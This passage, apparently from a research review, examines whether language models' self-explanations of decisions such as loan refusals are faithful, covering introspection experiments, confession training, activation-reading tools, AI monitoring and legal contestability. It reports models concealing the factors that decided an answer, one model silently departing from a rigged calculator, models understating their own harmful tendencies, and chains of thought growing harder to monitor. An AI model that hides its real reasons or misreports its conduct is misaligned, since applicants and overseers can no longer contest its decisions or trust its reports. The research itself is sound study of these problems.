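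Explanations from every model helped. They raised the observers' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because an observer who is already usually right has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a normalised gain of one third. The gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions.

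The observers might have benefited from any sensible discussion of the case, so the researchers replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that other models lack. But the substitute explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain did not depend on that information.

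*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that self-reports from older models also helped human observers. Reasons written after the answer helped language-model observers about as much as a chain of thought did. The benefit varied with the wording of the follow-up questions, and a weaker observer gained about twice as much as a stronger one.

### One applicant's case

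Explanations can be informative on average and still omit what mattered in a particular case. Imagine that a language model refuses 100 loan applications, 90 because of late payments and 10 because of the applicants' informal writing style. All 100 applicants have late payments on file, and all 100 refusal letters cite them. Someone who reads the letters will correctly learn that late payments matter to the model and will predict its other decisions better. But 10 of the letters give the wrong reason. The applicants who receive them perhaps have the best grounds for complaint, and they can't tell that their letters are wrong.

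Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved observers' predictions on average, but between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue towards four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

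Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to cases where they knew a hidden factor had decided the answer. They added a user's opinion to factual questions and kept the cases where it changed the answer. The opinion appeared as a reason in only 22.5% of explanations from Qwen3.5-9B and 12% of those from Gemma-4-12B, both small models. The explanations made an observer's predictions worse, with normalised gains of −8.3% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma, though the Qwen figure could be due to chance. These results are compatible with the positive average in the larger study, because Luo and colleagues deliberately selected cases where explanations are most likely to fail.

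A legal challenge concerns one decision, so evidence that a model's explanations are accurate on average is of limited use to the person who brings it. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to that person's data. A deployer that passes on the model's own explanation without testing it does not know whether the explanation meets this standard.

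Rerunning the model on her file would provide better evidence. In the nursing example, Candidate B's chances fell from 74% to 30% when the woman was changed to a man. A rejected man with the same profile could use those figures in a complaint, whereas the explanation would have covered only age and skills. But he would need access to the model, or a regulator or court willing to order the test.

Even then, the result would be a probability. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change the answer. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edited factor mattered. An investigator would have to run each version many times and try edits that should make no difference.

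### From small models to current ones

Many of these tests used small or old models, partly because they are cheap to run thousands of times. The results may not apply to today's models, and researchers disagree about the effect of size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* associates each doubling in size with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reverse the decision. This can't continue indefinitely, since a hundredfold increase in size would add about 80 points. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the smaller models, with no clear trend among the large commercial ones.

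Some tests also become less informative as models improve. Tests with planted hints depend on cases where the hint changes the answer, and crude hints change capable models' answers less often. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores a planted hint may still respond to an applicant's name or writing style, so finding no failures on these tests is not evidence that its self-reports are complete.

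The predictive test still works on capable models, and its results are the best available evidence about large commercial systems. It covered the leading models at the start of 2026, but newer ones have since overtaken them. It also used short profiles and yes-or-no answers. A deployer would have to repeat the test with its own model, prompt and applications. Developers are also trying to train models to report their reasons more accurately, and are trying to find ways to read those reasons from a model's internal activity.

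### Explanations that people can act on

Since faithfulness is hard to measure, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-reports by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. For example, a doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses, check it against the patient's records and make the decision herself. She can judge these arguments on their merits without knowing how the model produced them. A model could also use self-reports to put technical explanations from other methods into plain language, though it may distort them.

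This proposal works best when a person makes the decision. If the model has already refused the loan, the applicant needs to know why. A clear letter advising her to reduce her debts is easy to act on, but if the model was responding to her writing style, she could spend a year paying them off and still be refused. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this, and want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also think self-reports are not enough on their own when a model makes high-stakes decisions autonomously.

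A self-report may be most useful to someone contesting a decision when it commits the deployer to specific claims about their file. The loan applicant can check "two late payments, in March and June" against her bank statements, but she can't do that with "overall credit profile". If the payments belong to someone else with the same name, she can prove that the record is wrong even if she never learns how much they counted. She would still have no reason to suspect a factor that the letter left out.

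## Can models be trained or equipped to report their reasons truthfully?

Most of the unfaithful reports in the previous section came from language models that nobody had trained to describe their own decisions. Researchers are now trying to teach models to do this, and to build tools that read a model's reasons from its internal activity. A lender could use either approach to tell the loan applicant what really counted against her, but she would need a way to know whether to trust the result.

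### Privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own processing that an outside observer with the same data lacks. Suppose a language model has decided 10,000 loan applications, and an analyst has read every file and outcome. If the analyst can name the factors behind a refusal as accurately as the model can, the model's self-report is no more reliable than an informed guess.

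A report can also be accurate for the wrong reason. A lending model might have read in the lender's brochure that late payments are grounds for refusal. It could truthfully repeat this as its reason, then keep repeating it after further training had changed how it decides. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore count a report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded. An accurate report matches the model's behaviour, and a grounded one is produced by the process behind that behaviour.

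### Weights that the models had never seen written down

To test for self-knowledge, researchers need to know a model's real reasons and make sure that the model can't guess them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that they had made up at random:

1. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height.
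2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, who always took the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated from these, by logistic regression, the weights that the models were really using.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

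The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also could not infer the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. As a further check, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the same questions. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

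| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| By the original models, about the trained-in preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| By the trained models, about the same preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| About preferences the researchers had not trained in | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| About those preferences, after the further training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers trained the models further by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. After this training, the models' reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from between 25% and 30%. People's reports of the weights behind their own choices have reached, at best, a correlation of about 0.80 with the actual weights.

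The last two rows matter most for a lender, which does not know its model's true weights and so cannot train it to report them. The lender could instead train the model on invented preferences and hope that the skill carries over. The improvement suggests that it partly does, though common sense may have helped, since the models could guess that most people prefer a larger home.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes without introspection. The task was also easier than writing an honest refusal letter, because the models only had to rate the five attributes they were given. A loan model that accurately reported its weights for income, debt and late payments might still omit the influence of an applicant's writing style if nobody asked about it.

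### Training a copy to explain the original

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested privileged access more directly by training several models to explain the same target model. If the target has access to information about itself that other models lack, a copy of the target should learn to explain it best.

In one of their tasks, the researchers removed part of the input, such as a hint in a quiz question, and recorded whether the target's answer changed. They then trained other models, including a copy of the target, to predict whether it would change, given only the question. A lender could train a copy of its loan model in the same way to answer a question that might come up in a dispute, such as "Would the decision have changed without the sentence about the applicant's religion?" Anyone with access to the loan model could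 check the answer by deleting the sentence and running the model again.

In another task, the explainers received a pattern of internal activity from the target, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and described the kind of text that produces it. Another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 100. A copy of the target scored 76, while a related model with almost nine times as many parameters scored 64. Looking up the most similar known pattern scored 59.

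The copy's advantage shrank when the researchers first taught the larger model to translate the target's activity into its own format, after which the larger model scored 74. Llama 3 8B, an older model the same size as the target, scored 77. Privileged access in this task therefore seems to depend on similar internal representations, which closely related models share.

Li and colleagues left the target model unchanged and trained only the explainers. A lender that adopted this method would build its explainer from a copy of its own model. Training the explainer cannot alter how the lender's model decides, but the lender would have to retrain the explainer whenever it changed the model.

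### What changes inside a model when its reports become accurate

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the invented characters on Qwen3, a family of models with public parameters, so that they could examine the models' internal workings. They trained the models only on choices. Early in training, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preference weights it was using. Later in training, the correlation had risen to 0.92 for its choices and 0.83 for its reports. Two much smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of the truth.

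A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. When the researchers disabled parts of the training, layer by layer, the information about preferences turned out to sit five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately. They suspect that a model can put its preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for its existing language machinery to use them. In a further experiment that supports this, a mid-sized model that could not report accurately did much better when the researchers confined its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

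This suggested a way to recognise an accurate reporter without checking its reports. The researchers built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate reporter in each pair. They then measured how much the internal components each model used for choosing overlapped with those it used for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others.

Such a test would be valuable to a regulator when nobody can verify the reports directly. So far, it separates accurate models from inaccurate ones only on average, and in an artificial task. All the accurate models came from the late stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the early stage, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the stages.

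### Confessions

OpenAI has trained models to report when they have not followed instructions. In the method it described in December 2025, the model first answers the user and is then asked for a confession, a separate account of whether the answer followed the instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and never lowers the reward for the main answer because of it, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault. In tests on a version of GPT-5, the model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

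A lender could instruct a model to ignore religion and ask it after each refusal to confess any violation. But training a model to confess honestly requires a grader that can tell honest confessions from false ones. The grader can check a reported calculation against the record of the model's work, but that record may not show that a sentence about religion tipped a decision. To train the model to report such influences, a developer would have to rerun applications with the sentence removed and reward the confessions that match the results. Even then, the model could not report an influence it has no way of detecting.

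### Reading internal activity instead of asking

While a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry the information the model is working with. Several tools translate these numbers into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the error, and the researchers track progress with

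Share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / total variation in the activations)

The tools in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes or can grade the descriptions directly.

The tool's description draws on the model's activity while it was still deciding, whereas a self-report is written afterwards, so the description may pick up something the model never wrote down. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on that figure, and a separate method of tracing the model's computation supported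 this. A loan model might likewise use its own estimate instead of a credit bureau's figure and not mention this in its letter to the applicant.

Reading activations also avoids the risk that asking a model about its state will change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight small models to rate states such as how happy or focused they were, and compared the ratings with measurements of the models' activations. Where the two were clearly related, activations measured before the question explained 2% of the variation in the ratings, and those measured after it explained 13.6%. The question had shifted the state, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. These were mood-like states, not reasons for a decision, but a lender that asks a model for its reasons after a refusal may also get an answer shaped by the question.

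The main weakness of the activity-to-text tool is that it invents details. It made false statements about the model's input text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Its statements were more reliable when they described general themes or recurred from one word to the next. A description of a loan decision might therefore be right that the model was considering payment history but wrong that the applicant had missed a payment in May. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could count these errors by comparing the statements with the text, but they had no such check on statements about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an applicant would care about.

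Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind. Its interpretability team nevertheless judged on 3 December 2026 that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team wants better tools partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A monitor that is often wrong can still be useful, because staff can recheck whatever it flags, but a refused applicant needs the tool to be right about the decision in their case.

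### Could an outsider do as well?

Some results that seemed to show introspection can be matched without access to a model's internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which researchers sorted a model's internal states into two groups, then gave the model some examples and asked it to predict which group a new sentence would fall into. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could observe its own states. But a simple classifier that received only the words of the sentence, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model was little more accurate than if it had always named the larger group.

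They obtained a similar result for a study in which models read a text that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as a statement that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to predict whether the text or the learned fact would dominate their internal processing. A classifier that received only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right at least as often as the models.

In a third experiment, models had seemed able to detect when researchers tampered with their activations. Singh and colleagues added cases in which an unusual prompt, rather than tampering, pushed the model towards an idea. Four open models often reported tampering in these cases too. They could apparently detect that something was odd but not identify the cause.

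The preference-weight experiment holds up better. Singh and colleagues say it has strong controls against guessing from the input, but point out that the models may have been reciting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it. This matters to an applicant contesting a decision because a model reciting stored knowledge could report that it generally gives late payments a lot of weight, but not that a remark about her religion changed the outcome in her case.

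In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, including DiscrimEval, which checks for demographic bias in decisions about people. Three of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model then predicted in which situations it would show a behaviour more often, and the researchers compared its predictions with others that did not depend on self-knowledge.

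| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour | Correlation on the bias test |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| The model, about AI in general, from the same description | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| The model, about itself, after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| The model, about AI in general, after reading them | 0.28 | 0.26 |
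| Other models, about themselves, after reading them | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The models were no more accurate when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their behaviour differed more on the bias test than on most others, so similarity between models does not explain this result. The newest and largest models in the study were no better at identifying their own tendencies. When a high rate of a behaviour would be harmful, models reported rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A lender that asks its model whether it discriminates is therefore likely to get a generic answer that leans towards denial.

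These findings are compatible with the better results for Macbeth's condos. Plunkett and colleagues asked about a few numerical preferences the models had just learned, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about broad habits picked up throughout training. A language model that a lender has trained on its own past decisions would have both. It might report the lender's usual criteria fairly accurately but do poorly at reporting a prejudice it had acquired earlier.

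### What a court would need

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges assessing technical evidence to consider, among other things, whether an expert's method can be tested and how often it is wrong. A court applying the same criteria to a model's self-report would want a known error rate on the same kind of decision, proof that the rate was measured on the model version that made the disputed decision, and a test that the other side can repeat.

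The standard should matter most when a deployer uses a model's self-report to defend itself. An applicant who quotes the refusal letter against the lender can treat it as the lender's statement of its reasons, whether or not it is faithful. But if the lender offers the letter as proof that religion played no part in the decision, the court has to know how often such letters leave out a factor that affected the outcome.

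Suppose religion is the deciding factor in 5% of the lender's refusals. If the model's reports mention religion in 80% of those cases, and never in the others, a letter that does not mention it lowers the probability that religion was the deciding factor from 5% to about 1%. If the reports mention it in only 12% of those cases, which is close to what Arcuschin and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4, the probability falls only to 4.4%, so the omission is almost no evidence that the decision did not depend on religion.

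Researchers can already measure this rate, and a lender could do so by applying the method of Arcuschin and colleagues to its past applications. The published figures come from simulated applications and researchers' own prompts, so they do not give the error rate of any particular lender's system.

An error rate also applies only to the version of the model it was measured on. The Qwen3 model made similar choices at two stages of its training, but its reports were far more accurate at the later stage. Training a model to report better can also change its decisions. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour shifted, so the models' reports partly described what they used to do. A deployer that runs a model with published weights can keep an exact copy and test it, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the old version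 available.

Outsiders can repeat some tests on open models. Plunkett and colleagues have published their code and data, and Anthropic has released versions of its activity-to-text tool for several open models. To test a lender's own system, the applicant's expert would need permission to submit altered applications. To read its activations, the expert would also need the model's weights, which the leading American companies keep secret for their best models. The activity-to-text tool's output is also partly random, so two runs on the same activation can produce different descriptions. Both sides would have to agree in advance how many runs to make and how often a reason must appear before it counts.

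## Does a true explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose the loan applicant can trust the explanation that her two late payments took 16 points off her score and her debts took off another 10. To contest the refusal, she still has to show that it was wrong. The explanation is true whether or not the lender should have refused her, so she also needs a standard for judging the refusal.

### Explanations that clash with common sense

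Common sense is the obvious standard for judging a decision once it has been explained. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call intuition "the typical bridge from explanation to normative assessment". Someone learns how a model works, notices a rule that can't be right, and concludes that the model is flawed.

Rich Caruana and his colleagues examined a model that predicted how pneumonia patients would fare, and found that it treated asthma as a sign of a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, went to hospital sooner and received faster, more focused treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive. In another example, the developers of LIME found that an image classifier was telling wolves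 from huskies by the snow in the background.

Selbst and Barocas warn that these cases are unusually easy. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would have found this strange but could not have said whether it was a mistake. They also discuss a finding that employees who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. A rejected job applicant might think it absurd for an employer to consider her browser, yet it may still predict how long she would stay. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed.

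People are also good at inventing reasons for false patterns. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered the snow but disagreed about which animal stood in it. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

They therefore want developers to document why they built a model as they did, including whether a lender aimed to minimise defaults or maximise profit. Such records would help a court or regulator judge the model as a whole. The applicant has the narrower question of whether the lender decided her own case correctly.

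### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues tested the intuition argument formally. They judge a deployer by its own aims, so a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay makes a mistake if it refuses someone who would have repaid. They distinguish three decisions:

- **Ideal decision:** approve if she will repay
- **Warranted decision:** approve if p(x) > τ
- **Actual decision:** approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

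Here x is her true data, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those data will repay, and τ is the lender's threshold. The lender has only x̃, the data in its file, and p̂, its model's estimate of the probability. The actual decision can differ from the warranted one because the file, the model, or both are wrong.

They derive four levels of error from these definitions. They call a decision "contestable" at one of the first three levels if an error exists at that level, even if the applicant cannot prove it.

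| Level | Meaning in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused her, but her true data warranted approval at its own threshold |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The lender's model would make the wrong decision about someone with similar data |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data, even if the decision is right |

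A refusal can be wrong at the normative level and still be warranted. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose whole record suggests she will default, but who later wins the lottery and repays. No lender could have predicted the win, so in practice most challenges concern the epistemic level.

If the lender's file is accurate, an epistemic error implies both kinds of "somewhere" error, because the applicant counts as one of the people with similar data. The reverse does not hold, because the model may be wrong about someone like her but right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations, even combined with correct intuitions, can establish only the two kinds of "somewhere" error, which are not enough to overturn a decision.

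### Why a clash proves only an error nearby

For example, suppose the original loan formula scores everyone correctly, but the lender's model is a faulty version that adds 12 points for anyone who owes more than 20,000. The applicant owes exactly 20,000, so she doesn't get the extra points.

| Debt (thousands) | Correct score | Model's score | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
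| 19 | 50.5 | 50.5 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 20 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 21 | 49.5 | 61.5 | Refusal | Approval |

According to a counterfactual explanation, the lender would have approved her if she had owed 1,000 more. The explanation is faithful to the lender's model, but the outcome it describes is absurd. She can fairly object that two such similar applicants should get the same decision, and that more debt should not help anyone get approved.

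Her objection proves that the model is wrong about her, an imagined applicant who owes 21,000, or both, but it does not show which. In this case the model is wrong about the imagined applicant, so correcting it would mean refusing both of them.

LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for similar applications, would detect the same quirk. If it tested debts from 18,000 to 22,000 in steps of 1,000 and weighted them equally, its fitted line would rise by 3.1 points for each extra thousand of debt. This slope proves that the model is inaccurate only if the line fits the model's scores closely enough. If a scoring rule never raised the score as debt increased, the average squared gap between its scores and this line would be at least 19.22, the gap for the best-fitting flat line. The gap for the lender's model is only 8.64, so its score must rise with debt somewhere in that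 range.

That is weaker evidence than the counterfactual, because a wrong score can still lead to the right decision. If the bonus were 5 points instead of 12, LIME would still show that debt raises the score. But the applicant who owes 21,000 would score 54.5, and the lender would correctly refuse her.

An anchor for a refusal can likewise conflict with a rule that experts consider sufficient for approval. If the model refuses 95% of the similar applications that satisfy the anchor, and more than 5% of all similar applications satisfy both rules, the model must be refusing some people it should approve. If fewer satisfy both, the model could be approving all of them as exceptions to the anchor.

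This result is less damaging to explanations than it may seem, because the person in Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for anchors falls just outside the experts' rule. Someone who satisfies a rule that really is sufficient for approval has a good case against a refusal, though she could make that case without seeing the anchor.

They also found a clash in the German Credit data. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. They picked this case because it had the closest counterfactual of all the refusals, and they let the model grow complex enough to overfit its training data. The model was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example shows that such clashes can occur, but a lender's working model may produce far fewer of them.

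Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a clash can start a challenge, but consider it a weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. An applicant who learns that more debt would have got her the loan could reasonably ask for a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard for triggering one, but she could not yet demand the loan.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, also called the Rashomon effect, in which models that are about equally accurate disagree about the same person. This can happen when developers train a model again with different arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from.

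For any one applicant, the disagreement sets a minimum on how often such models are wrong:

Probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate models, and 35 of them would approve the applicant. The 65 that refuse her are wrong if she should get the loan, and the 35 that approve her are wrong if she should not. Either way, at least 35 of the 100 are wrong, so the estimated lower bound on the share of such models that are wrong about her is 0.35.

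The chance that her refusal was wrong may be lower than 35%. The 35% bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decided, but the lender's model has already refused her. If refusal was correct, the 35 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, so the lender's model is not among them. To estimate the chance that this refusal was wrong, she would need to know how often applicants should be approved when 35 of the models would approve them and 65 would refuse.

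The bound is also the same whether the lender's model is in the majority or the minority. It would still be 0.35 if 65 models approved her and 35 refused, although she would then have a much better argument for the loan.

The 0.35 means that her result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice. Two models drawn at random would give her the same decision only about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545). This is a good reason for the lender to have someone look at her file, though it isn't evidence that she would repay.

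The theorem behind the bound assumes that the data on file are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. The result also depends on which models are compared. A lender could hide disagreement by training near-copies of the model it uses, while an applicant's expert could exaggerate it by including models that nobody would deploy. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random from the plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the applicant's data. The estimate also tends to be too low when few models are compared. If the true figure is 0.35, comparing only two models gives an average estimate of about 0.23.

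The models' scores can help explain the disagreement. If they all fall between 58 and 62, the applicant is a borderline case, and small differences between models can change the result. If they range from 30 to 80, the data support very different predictions about people like her.

Models may disagree less often than the theory allows. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants could disagree about as many as 40%, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. But they may make mostly the same mistakes and rarely disagree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined this using data from RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They trained models on prisoners released from 2010 onwards, using a data set of about 17,500 releases. Many models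 performed similarly, and they agreed about individual prisoners substantially more often than they would in the worst case.

For the disagreements that remain, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender that copied this policy would approve anyone approved by at least one of its equally accurate models. The applicant would get her loan, but with 100 models the lender would probably also approve many people who default. Sending divided cases to a loan officer would cost less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) supports a similar approach. It found that combining several medical prediction models and letting them abstain reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy.

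A person can use this evidence only if the deployer produces it. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggests that providers measure how much their models disagree about each individual, and connects this to the act's rules on accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to such information. But the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which may not cover the other 99 models, because the lender never applied them to her.

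When a person makes the final decision, disagreement between models may not affect the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have largely lacked evidence on this question. If a loan officer reviewed an applicant's file, the applicant would therefore also have to show that the score influenced the officer.

### Wrong data and facts the model never saw

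Wrong data, such as late payments by someone with the same name, are a more direct ground for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. The lender can hardly dispute this, because it relies on the same model for everyone else.

This argument requires neither common sense nor a probability, but it works only if the correction is large enough to change the decision. If it isn't, as when only one of the late payments is false, she could ask how many equally accurate models would approve someone with her corrected record. She has to correct the record first because the multiplicity bound assumes that the data are right.

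The remaining kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts that the model did not use but that would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a professor who accuses a student of cheating. The student can produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or a version history to show that she wrote the work herself. The loan applicant might likewise prove that both late payments, though hers, date from a period when her employer failed to pay her wages, which the lender's formula has no input for.

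The argument for considering such evidence rests on philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker weighs all of it optimally.

Real lenders can't count on doing that. A loan officer can't use the formula to work out how much the unpaid wages should matter. If he ignores both late payments, the applicant scores 66 and gets the loan, but if he counts them at half their usual weight, she scores 58 and is refused. She also chooses what to submit, so he may hear about the unpaid wages but not about money she owes a relative. Even a policy that reduces mistakes on average can still lead to a mistake in her case.

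Freiesleben and colleagues expect these disputes to end in negotiation, where the applicant has to explain why her evidence matters enough. They think a deployer has most reason to listen when its model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person. Predictive multiplicity can therefore strengthen a case based on overruling evidence. A lender has less reason to dismiss an applicant's account of her late payments if its models split 35 to 65 on her application than if they all reject it.

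### Which failures a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote consider the ways decisions go wrong and ask, for each one, whether a counterfactual explanation would help someone notice it.

| Failure | What a counterfactual can reveal | What the person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | That changing a forbidden factor would have changed the result | A test of the right factor, and further evidence if the discrimination was indirect |
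| A general pattern that does not fit the person | Which pattern the model relied on | Knowledge of why she is an exception |
| An error in the data or calculation | The error, if the statement happens to mention the wrong figure | A way to check the record and the calculation |

A true explanation can help an applicant most when it reveals discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside and ask only whether the lender correctly judged the applicant's chance of repaying. But if the law forbids the lender to consider religion, she has strong grounds for a challenge once she learns that it would have approved her if her religion alone had been different. Her objection is that the lender broke the law, so it doesn't matter whether the explanation sounds sensible or whether religion helped predict repayment in the lender's data.

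But she may never receive that explanation. A module that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only that another year of work experience would have been enough. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual that involves a forbidden factor, whether or not it is the smallest change.

Testing one factor at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but offer an interview to a white man with the same qualifications. A deployer would discover this only by changing both together. With five characteristics that each have two values, there are 31 combinations of changes to test.

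Indirect discrimination is harder to prove. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, could not get interviews for low-skill service jobs because of his personality test results. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could show that better results would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his condition had lowered his results and was not relevant enough to the work to justify rejecting him. Huang and Grote note that reports from his previous jobs indicated that the disorder had not affected his performance. Another applicant could receive the same explanation but have no such reports.

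Their example of a pattern that does not fit the person is an imagined patient called Yaojun. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and according to a counterfactual explanation, the risk would not be high if he were not vegan. This sounds reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. Someone looking for absurd explanations would miss this error. The counterfactual helps Yaojun only because he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern does not apply to him and can then use his diagnosis as evidence to overrule the prediction.

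Counterfactuals reveal errors in data or calculation only by luck, as with the false late payments. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of an error in her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her which ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers is already below it. If the bank shows her the record instead, the record has to include the ratio as well as her debts and income, or she would not notice that the bank had used the wrong formula on the right figures.

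### True reasons that lead to another refusal

Someone who cannot contest a refusal may accept it and try to qualify next time. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a study of how language models explain decisions made by fixed rules, found that a true explanation can also fail to help her do this.

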